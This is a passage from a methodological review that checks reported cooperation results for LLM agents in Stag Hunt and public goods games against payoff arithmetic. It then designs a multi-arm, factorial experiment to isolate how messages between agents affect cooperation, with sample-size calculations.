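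Neither of these studies let agents exchange free messages, and no published cooperation-game study that compares messages with silence appears to include a model released in 2026. Because the baselines differ this much, the same model could show a large gain from messages under an aggressive instruction and none under a neutral one.

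## Reproducing the Stag Hunt result

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, by Hachem Madmoun and Salem Lahlou, reports a rise in cooperation from 0% to 96.7% in a four-player Stag Hunt. Other versions of the paper give 48.3% instead of 96.7%.

### Two versions of one result

Madmoun and Lahlou ran the game with two kinds of groups. Mixed groups had one Mixtral, one Qwen, one Llama and one DeepSeek agent. Coalition groups had two agents from each of two model families.

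| Group | No messages, both versions | Messages, earlier version | Messages, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| Coalition | 52.2% | 50% | 100% |

The earlier figures come from a January 2026 preprint (a version that authors post online themselves). The 48.3% also appears in the abstract in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference held that March. The later figures come from a revised preprint that was online by that month.

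Madmoun and Lahlou give no reason for the change in the revised preprint. The conference archive's page shows no correction, and their university's repository still has the lower figure. They also changed their description of one-word messages from a "robust" coordination mechanism to a "near-perfect" one.

The revised appendix states that the main benefit of messages in coalition groups is "not increasing cooperation attempts" but avoiding failed ones. This sentence seems to be left over from the earlier version, because it makes sense if the rate fell from 52.2% to 50% but not if it rose to 100%.

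### What the payoffs rule out

The payoffs provide an independent check. Let u be the group cooperation rate and c the share of individual moves that are stag. With 10 points each for a unanimous stag hunt, 3 for hare and 0 for a failed stag hunt,

average payoff per round = 10u + 3(1 − c).

Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents in coalition groups with messages averaged 30.0 points per match, with a standard deviation of 0.0. According to their list of rules, this experiment had three rounds, so an average of 30 means 10 points per round, which is possible only if every agent hunted stag in every round. If half the moves had been hare, the average could not have exceeded 19.5.

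However, the prompt for the no-message condition announces ten rounds, and a player who hunts hare in all ten also earns 30. If the matches with messages lasted ten rounds, all four players could finish with exactly 30 only by hunting hare every time, and cooperation would have been 0%. Neither version reports that figure. The payoffs rule out the earlier figure of 50% whether the matches lasted three rounds or ten, and they support 100% if the matches lasted three.

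The revised text gives no such average for mixed groups, so the evidence for 96.7% is less direct. Both figures with messages exactly doubled, allowing for rounding (29/60 is 48.3% and 29/30 is 96.7%), while both figures without messages stayed the same. New matches would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, but a counting error would explain it. With messages, each agent takes two turns per round, one to send a word and one to move. If the earlier analysis divided stag moves by all turns, it would have halved the rate with messages but not the rate without them. This is an inference from the numbers, since Madmoun and Lahlou don't explain the revision.

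### What 0% might mean

Madmoun and Lahlou don't state how many Stag Hunt matches they ran, or whether their cooperation rate counts moves or unanimous rounds. The figures fit 30 matches of three rounds, since 87 of 90 rounds is 96.7% and 47 of 90 is 52.2%. They ran 30 matches per condition in another experiment.

If there were 30 matches, the 52.2% was probably a group rate. If it were a share of the 360 individual moves, there would be 188 stag moves and 172 hare moves, and the hare moves would have earned 516 points. The average payoff in this condition was 17.9 points, or about 2,148 in total for 120 players. The remaining 1,632 points would have to come from unanimous stag rounds worth 40 points each, which makes 40.8 rounds. Rounding in the reported average is too small to explain the fraction.

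Every mixed group contained all four models. If one of them always hunted hare when there were no messages, the group rate would be 0% even if the other three always hunted stag. In that extreme case, 75% of individual moves would be cooperative, and messages would have to change only one model's behaviour to raise the group rate.

The same assumption could explain why coalition groups did better. Four families can form six pairs, and each family is absent from three of them. If only one family always hunted hare and the experimenters chose pairs at random, about half the coalition groups would succeed. If the other families always hunted stag, the average payoff would be 17.25, close to the reported 17.9. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from the same family share behavioural patterns that help them coordinate, which may be true, but the results could arise without such patterns.

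Other experiments have found much higher cooperation in a Stag Hunt without messages. Ilami and Heydari found that groups of ten Qwen agents coordinated on stag without messages under nearly every arrangement. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports high rates of stag hunting in a two-player version before agents learned how similar their partner was to them. Choosing stag requires less confidence with one partner than with three, so the results don't contradict each other, but a rise from 0% is clearly not typical of the game.

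### Six rounds or ten

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a public goods game with punishment. Each of four players received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. After seeing the contributions, a player could spend tokens to punish others, and each token spent cost the target three. The program multiplied the common pool by 1.6 in one version and by 4.0 in the other.

With four players and a multiplier of 4.0, each contributed token returns one token to every player, including the contributor. A purely selfish player therefore gains nothing by free-riding, and even a slight risk of punishment makes contributing the better choice. Contributions rose from 55% to 100% with messages, but the payoffs created no conflict of interest for the messages to overcome.

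The reported payoffs also don't fit the stated length of ten rounds. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 80 tokens per round, or 800 over ten rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou report an average of 480.0 and call it optimal, but that is the payoff from six rounds of full contribution. They report 480.0 again, also with full cooperation, for a separate test with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview.

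The matches with messages probably lasted six rounds. Punishment could instead have destroyed the other 320 tokens per player, but there were no free-riders to punish, and it is unlikely to have produced the same average twice. In the appendix, a lesson that a stronger model wrote for agents in another experiment refers to a six-round public goods game, although the rules give that stage three rounds. So the length of a game did sometimes differ from its description.

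The matches without messages seem to have been longer. At a multiplier of 4.0, players who together contribute 55% of their tokens earn an average of 53 per round before punishment. Six rounds would earn them 318, well below the reported 457.9, so the matches must have lasted at least nine rounds. The last column of the table assumes ten rounds without messages and six with them.

| Multiplier | Condition | Contribution rate | Reported payoff | Payoff per round |
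|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No messages | 48% | 184.4 | 18.4 |
| 1.6 | Messages | 71% | 127.5 | 21.3 |
| 4.0 | No messages | 55% | 457.9 | 45.8 |
| 4.0 | Messages | 100% | 480.0 | 80.0 |

If this is right, payoffs per round went up with messages at a multiplier of 1.6, and one of the paper's conclusions is wrong. Madmoun and Lahlou report that messages at that multiplier raised contributions but lowered payoffs, because agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

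Exploitation can't explain a lower average, because free-riding only moves tokens from one player to another. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, and only punishment destroys tokens. If both conditions lasted ten rounds, the average loss to punishment must have risen from about 73 to 158 tokens per player. If the matches with messages lasted only six rounds, the loss was about 7 tokens per round in both conditions, and the total was lower because there were fewer rounds. These calculations assume that the contribution rate is the share of tokens contributed, which the paper doesn't state explicitly.

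Another table in the paper shows that a rate can mislead without a definition. For one group of agents in the ten-round game with a multiplier of 1.6, it reports a cooperation rate of 0.0% and an average payoff of 251.1. A group that contributes nothing can't average more than 200. These agents must have contributed at least 43% of their tokens, so 0.0% can't mean that nobody contributed.

Those agents were part of a test of whether the content of added text mattered. Some agents played simpler games first, and the program added lessons from those games to their later prompts. With real lessons, the average payoff was 153.6. Replacing the lessons with generic advice such as "Consider your options carefully" raised it to 251.1, compared with 211.7 for agents that had neither earlier games nor lessons. Generic text may therefore have improved results by itself. A similar control for the one-word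 messages would have helped show whether the words' content mattered, but Madmoun and Lahlou did not run one.

### The June 2026 follow-up

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou used the same four models, payoffs and one-word messages. All four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds in the baseline, and in 70% when the prompt also stated that every word was visible. Both 95% intervals end below 96.7%. Agents chose stag in 89% of individual moves in the baseline and 82% with the added statement.

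The payoff formula gives 8.0 points per round for the baseline, which matches the reported average, so there is no sign of a counting error. However, the two studies differ in several ways.

| Feature | Original | Follow-up baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0 |
| Rounds per match | Three, according to the rules | Five |
| Number of matches | Not stated | 20 |
| Models' positions | Random in each match | Fixed |
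| System prompt | None printed | Calls each agent "rational" |
| Action prompt | Labels stag the best outcome for the group and hare the safe one | No such labels |
| Measure | Undefined cooperation rate | Rates for rounds and for moves |
| No-message condition | Yes | No |

The gap between the two results depends on what the original 96.7% measures. If it is the share of moves that were stag, the follow-up's figure is 89% over the full matches and 92% in the first three rounds, so the gap is about 8 points or 5 points. If it is the share of rounds in which every player chose stag, as the arithmetic suggests, the gap is about 20 points over the full matches. Counting only the first three rounds might narrow that gap but would not close it, because the share of unanimous rounds can't exceed the 92% of moves that were stag.

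The other differences could raise or lower cooperation. A temperature of 0 turns a model's slight preference for stag or hare into a constant choice. Lorè and Heydari found that messages clearly changed one model's choices in one framing at temperature 0 but not at 0.8. Calling the agents rational may also lead them to give more weight to the risk that their partner will choose hare. Changing one feature at a time would show which ones matter, but neither study did this.

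Fixed positions and a temperature of 0 also limit what we can learn from 20 matches. The models start each match with the same prompts in the same positions, and El Mir and colleagues attribute the remaining randomness to minor variation in how providers process requests in batches. The margin of 13 points around the baseline rate reflects that variation, but not the effects of a different temperature, seating order or wording. If the variation between matches stayed the same, running 100 matches per condition, as Lorè and colleagues did, would reduce the margin to about 6 points.

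The follow-up had no condition without messages, so it retested only the cooperation rate with messages. The 0% rate without messages comes from the original experiment, which Madmoun and Lahlou call a pilot study. They also write that GPT-4o and o1-preview showed "identical patterns", but they tested those models in the public goods game with a multiplier of 4.0, not in the Stag Hunt.

### Citing and repeating the result

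El Mir and colleagues cite the conference paper for the rise to 96.7%, but the figure in its abstract is 48.3%. A reader who checks the reference will find nothing to explain the difference. Citations to a paper with several versions need to identify the version. A meta-analysis that took its number from the conference abstract would probably include the wrong figure.

Other researchers have repeated some cooperation experiments more fully. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* replicated the GovSim results of Piatti and colleagues "to a large degree", including their claims about model size. *Reproducibility Study* reran GovSim with recent small open models such as Phi-4. The four-player Stag Hunt seems to have been retested only in the follow-up, which shares an author with the original. El Mir and colleagues released their code and raw model responses, so others can recount the moves.

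Rerunning the experiment may become harder because researchers can use GPT-4o and o1-preview only while OpenAI offers them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can still run the four open models. The follow-up also identifies GPT-4o only as "gpt-4o", without a dated version, so a later run under the same name might use a different model.

Replacing a missing model can change how the others behave. After the follow-up's scripted player broke its promise to hunt stag, GPT-4o switched to hare for the rest of the match in all 27 of its four-player matches, but in only 10 of its 27 matches with five or six players. Mixtral switched every time at every group size. The larger groups also contained different models, so the change in GPT-4o's behavior could come from the number of players or from which models it played with.

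## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Separating the possible causes takes more than two conditions. An experimenter can run a series of conditions, or arms, changing one factor from each to the next.

### Why sorting the messages is not enough

A simpler experiment, which runs only the communication condition, sorts the messages by content and compares the moves that follow, can't isolate the effect of the messages, because an agent disposed to cooperate may also be more likely to propose cooperation. Suppose half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 30%, and that messages have no effect on anyone's moves. If 80% of the cooperative agents propose cooperation but only 20% of the others do, the cooperation rate will be 78% among agents who made a proposal and 42% among the rest, a 36-point gap due entirely to which agents write the proposals.

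*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, 180 of them against GPT-5.2, which is now well behind the best models. People cooperated with it in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% when they could chat once before each game. The chat and no-chat groups came from different universities, but the instructions and software were the same.

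A program then sorted the messages into twelve categories. After a chat before the game, 94.4% of the speakers' next moves were cooperative. Among speakers who had proposed cooperation, the figure was 94.6%. These figures pool people with GPT-5.2, which nearly always opened with cooperation even without a chat. No category could have exceeded the average by more than 5.6 percentage points, so even a strong effect would be hidden. Speakers who proposed nothing are also a poor comparison group, because nearly half of them had read a proposal from their partner.

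When players could chat before every round, they cooperated only 58.3% of the time after messages about forgiveness or repair, compared with 85.7% overall. The messages probably didn't cause the defections, because players send them in games where cooperation has already broken down, and typically use them to announce one more defection before a return to cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos call these figures descriptive associations.

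Sorting messages is much more informative when the experimenter also randomizes something. In Vanberg's experiment, pairs of people chatted, and then a random draw gave one person in each pair a choice between a selfish and a generous division of money. In pairs that stayed together, 73% of the people who had promised to be generous were generous, compared with 52% of those who hadn't promised. That gap could arise because generous people are more likely to make promises.

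But Vanberg also gave half the deciders a new recipient after the chat. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation. When the new recipient had received a promise from someone else, 54% of deciders were generous, whether or not they had made a promise themselves. If promisers were simply more generous people, they should still have been generous more often than the others after the switch. The comparison includes only 56 decisions by people who hadn't promised, so a moderate difference in generosity could have gone unnoticed.

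*SwarmSafe-Delta* sorts messages by what they recommend and also tests the effect of replacing each one with neutral text. In 219 cases, the message recommended acting at once. Agents broke a safety rule in 218 of these cases with the real message and in 21 with neutral text. In another 713 cases, the message recommended a check first, and violations fell from 39 with neutral text to none with the real message. Each message is compared with its replacement in the same situation, so a difference in situations can't explain either result.

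### A series of arms

The same idea can extend to every part of a communication phase. Suppose two agents running on the same model play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in an experiment with six arms. All six use the same payoffs, the same information about the game's length and the same layout for past moves. The rates below are invented.

| Arm | What comes before the move | Cooperation rate | Change |
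|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Only the rules and past moves | 40% | |
| Private note | The agent writes a note about the game, which stays in its context | 46% | +6 |
| Communication wording | The prompt describes a channel and asks for a message to the other player, but the program delivers nothing | 55% | +9 |
| Unrelated text | The agent writes a message and reads irrelevant text under its partner's name | 52% | −3 |
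| Message from another match | The agent reads a real message that a different player wrote in a different match | 63% | +11 |
| Real message | The agent reads what its partner wrote | 80% | +17 |

The steps add up to the full rise of 40 points (6 + 9 − 3 + 11 + 17). A researcher who ran only the first and last arms would credit all 40 to the messages, but only 17 come from the actual partner's message. Another 11 come from reading a relevant message of any origin, and the remaining 12 appear before the agent has read anything relevant.

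The steps always add up to the difference between the first and last rates, because every rate in between is added once and subtracted once. The sum therefore doesn't confirm that each step has isolated the right ingredient, which depends on how well neighbouring arms match apart from that ingredient.

If extra reasoning explains the rise, most of it should appear with the private note. If the wording explains it, cooperation in the third arm should already be close to 80%. The social-context explanation is harder to tie to a single arm, because both the description of the channel and the partner's name on a text remind the agent of another player. An extra arm that shows the unrelated text without a named source would separate the effect of the name from that of the text.

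The closest published series comes from *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, in which agents solve problems together by exchanging internal numerical states. On a set of competition mathematics problems, messages raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model by 15.00 percentage points. Messages about a different problem produced 8.33 of those points, and the right message added 6.67. On easier arithmetic problems, the same model did 1.00 point worse with messages than without. Receiving any message lowered accuracy by 6.17 points and receiving the right one raised it by 5.17, so the total change understates how much the messages mattered.

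### Borrowing messages from other matches

A borrowed message has to make sense where it appears. If it refers to a success that never happened, the agent may conclude that its partner is confused. The program can avoid the worst mismatches by borrowing only from the same round of a match that had the same pair of moves in the previous round as the current one. It can't match the whole history, because nine rounds allow 4⁹ = 262,144 different sequences of joint moves.

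The borrowed messages should come from matches in the real-message arm. Otherwise, the two arms may differ in how friendly their messages are, as well as in whether the actual partner wrote them.

A message taken from the wrong context can leave an agent worse off than no message. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) tested this with agents that pass each other internal states while answering science questions. Accuracy was 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a message from a question that had a different answer. Of the 34-point difference between the right and wrong messages, only about 8 points are a gain over no message, and the other 26 are harm from misleading information. In a Stag Hunt, an "I will hunt hare" message taken from another game could do similar harm if the actual partner plans to hunt stag.

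The opposite problem is more likely in cooperation games. If nearly every agent writes "let's both pick A", replacing the partner's message with one from another match changes almost nothing, so the last step would be close to zero even if agents read and trusted every word. The 17 points in the example therefore measure the effect of having this partner's message, while the effect of all relevant content is closer to 28 points, the difference between unrelated text and real messages. Researchers should report how often the borrowed message announces a different move from the real one, because a small last step means little if the announced moves rarely differ.

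Li and colleagues addressed a related problem in question answering, where a replacement may change more or fewer answers than the real messages do. They resampled the results from irrelevant inputs, including messages written for other questions, until these inputs changed as many answers as the real messages did. This matching makes it harder to mistake the effect of a stronger disturbance for the effect of useful content. A game needs an equivalent measure, such as how often each message changes the next move in a replay.

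A real message may also help either because it reveals what the partner plans to do or because it fits the history of this match better than a borrowed one. To separate these explanations, the program could ask the receiver's own model, in a separate call, to write the message it would send in the partner's position. That message would fit the history but contain no information about the partner's plan. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* includes a similar control. On arithmetic problems, the small Qwen model did 5.17 points better with the sender's message than with one about another problem, but 2.00 points worse than with a message it had generated itself. The second difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the model needed a separate sender.

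### When the order of the steps changes the answer

The series adds its ingredients in one order. If the ingredients interact, adding them in another order can divide the same total among them differently. The next table extends the invented example to texts without a named source.

| Text before the move | No named source | Partner named as source |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 57% | 52% |
| From another match | 59% | 63% |

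Replacing unrelated text that has no named source with a relevant message from the partner raises cooperation by 6 percentage points, from 57% to 63%. Adding the partner's name first lowers cooperation by 5 points, and making the content relevant then raises it by 11. Making the content relevant first raises cooperation by 2 points, and adding the name then raises it by 4. Both figures for the content's effect, 11 points and 2, are correct, because the effect depends on whether the partner's name is already there.

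Ingredients interacted in this way in the replays by Lorè and colleagues, where putting the partner's name on the same dummy text worsened its effect on the steadiness of Qwen's choices by almost 16 points.

A factorial design solves the problem by running every combination, as in the four cells above. Researchers can then report the effect of content with and without the partner's name, along with the interaction, which here is 11 − 2 = 9 points. They can also average each effect over the two orders, which gives 6.5 points for content and −0.5 for the name. These averages still sum to 6, but on their own they don't show that content barely helps without a named source.

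Anwar and Georgalos tested chat before every round with both human partners and GPT-5.2, but they tested silence only with GPT-5.2, so their experiment can't show whether chat's effect depends on the partner. People cooperated with the model 49% of the time in silence and 85% with chat, and with other people 76% of the time with chat. If human pairs would have cooperated 40% of the time in silence, chat has the same 36-point effect with either partner. If they would have cooperated 60% of the time, the effect is only 16 points with a human partner.

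Each ingredient that can be present or absent doubles the number of arms, so four ingredients need 16 arms and five need 32. Some combinations are also impossible, since a program can't deliver a partner's real message if the partner never wrote one. But it can have the partner write the message in a separate call and then leave it out of the partner's own context. An agent can then read a message without having written one in the same context, which the six-arm series never tests.

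A manageable compromise is to run the six arms first, then a small factorial experiment on content and attribution, the two ingredients that seem most likely to interact based on the evidence from Qwen.

### Controls that send a signal of their own

The communication-wording arm is the hardest to build. If the prompt's line for the other player's message is empty, an agent may treat the blank as a refusal to talk and predict that the other player will defect. Cooperation would then fall, making real messages look more effective than they are. A blank can also disrupt behaviour because it is unfamiliar, as Lowe and colleagues warned.

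One remedy is to leave the line out and tell the agents in every communication arm that the program delivers messages only in some matches. Agents then can't infer anything about their partner from a missing message. But telling agents that some messages go undelivered may itself make them cautious. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, groups whose prompts mentioned hidden words almost never cooperated fully, although those prompts also included a pointed question about safety.

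Another remedy is to tell agents in advance that each message will be delivered only after the move. Agents still write for an audience, but the messages they receive can't affect that move. *SwarmSafe-Delta* includes a late-delivery condition, without the announcement. Agents broke rules in 22.7% of cases when the message arrived on time, in 4.2% when the program hid it and in 1.7% when it arrived too late. In a repeated game, a late message can still affect the next round, so this control works only for a single round or for the first move.

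Scrambling the word order of a sentence can leave much of its meaning intact, since a language model may still understand "A pick both let's". A one-word message has no word order to change, and rearranging the letters of "stag" gives "tags" or nonsense. Replacing the word with one from another match would usually swap "stag" for "stag", because 73% of the messages in the cooperative rounds of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* were "stag".

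Random digits are not a safe substitute either, since they made cooperative Mistral agents less cooperative in the experiment by Buscemi and colleagues. A test of whether content matters therefore needs messages at least a sentence long and more than one kind of replacement. If two supposedly neutral replacements produce very different cooperation rates, at least one of them is itself affecting cooperation.

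The experiment should also test the program by having it insert an agent's message from the same match. The results should then be the same as in the real-message arm, except for sampling noise. Any larger difference would point to an error in how the program inserts the text.

### How many matches the comparison needs

Suppose that each match produces one yes-or-no result, such as whether a chosen agent cooperates in the last round. To compare two arms with true cooperation rates p₁ and p₂, the number of matches needed in each arm is roughly

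n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With p₁ = 0.63 for borrowed messages and p₂ = 0.80 for real ones, each arm needs 7.85 × (0.2331 + 0.16) / 0.0289, or about 107 matches.

| Comparison in the invented series | Difference in points | Matches needed per arm |
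|---|---|---|
| Silence and real messages | 40 | 20 |
| Borrowed and real messages | 17 | 107 |
| Unrelated text and borrowed messages | 11 | 314 |
| Private note and communication wording | 9 | 481 |
| Silence and private note | 6 | 1,065 |
| Communication wording and unrelated text | 3 | 4,336 |

Twenty matches per arm are enough to detect the whole 40-point rise, but far too few to show how much of it the partner's message causes. The 95% interval around the 17-point difference would run from about −10 to +44 points, so the data would be compatible with the message having no effect or causing the entire rise. An experiment of that size would fail to detect the 17-point difference more than three times out of four.

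Running all six arms at 107 matches each takes 642 matches. If a match has ten rounds and each agent needs one call per round for its move and another for its message, that is about 23,500 model calls, far fewer than Lorè and colleagues needed for their 19,200 matches. Testing all five steps makes at least one false positive more likely. Dividing the 5% threshold by five corrects for this, but detecting the 17-point step then takes 159 matches per arm instead of 107.

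Detecting the 9-point interaction between content and attribution would take more matches, about 940 in each of its four cells, because its estimate combines the sampling error of four rates. Detecting the 3-point step would be harder still, and researchers may reasonably decide not to try. They can report an interval for that step instead of treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

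Pairing matches could reduce the number the experiment needs. The program could generate both agents' first messages once, save them, and then start three matches from that point, one each with real, borrowed and unrelated text. The effect of an unusually persuasive or muddled opening would then largely cancel out when the three are compared. *SwarmSafe-Delta* uses this method for single decisions. In a repeated game, the matches diverge after the first move, so pairing would probably help less in later rounds.

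### Why ten rounds are not ten matches

Counting rounds instead of matches would overstate the sample size, because moves within a match are not independent. Twenty matches of ten rounds contain 200 moves by the chosen agent in each arm. Treating these moves as independent would shrink the interval around the 17-point difference from 27 points either way to about 9, which would make the difference look convincing.

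But the rounds of a match are not independent, because one early defection can lead to several more. In the extreme case, an agent repeats its first move for the rest of the match, and nine of the ten rounds add no information. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if rounds of the same match are no more alike than rounds of different matches and 1 if they are all the same. With m rounds per match,

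effective number of rounds = total rounds / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The 200 rounds are equivalent to about 36 independent rounds if ρ is 0.5, and to 20, the number of matches, if ρ is 1. Counting both players' moves doesn't solve the problem, because each player reacts to the other.

The remedy is to analyse whole matches. Lorè and colleagues had 344,898 pairs of consecutive moves, but they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole matches from the 19,161 usable ones. Similarly, Anwar and Georgalos averaged each person's rounds against GPT-5.2 into a single value before comparing conditions.

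Sometimes the independent unit is larger than a match. Vanberg's participants changed partners after every round, so one person's behaviour could affect many others in the same session. Vanberg therefore based the main tests on six session averages rather than the 768 decisions. One part of *SwarmSafe-Delta* has 240 sets of results from 12 tasks, and the analysis treats each task as one unit.

The prompt raises the same issue for language models. If all 642 matches use one wording, they provide plenty of evidence about that wording but test only one way to word a communication phase. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, a separate study by Lorè and Heydari, used three wordings and found that heavy rewording cut the measured effect on Qwen's steadiness by 70% in the business framing. To draw conclusions about messages in general, researchers would have to run all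 six arms under several wordings and check whether the 17-point step appears with each wording.
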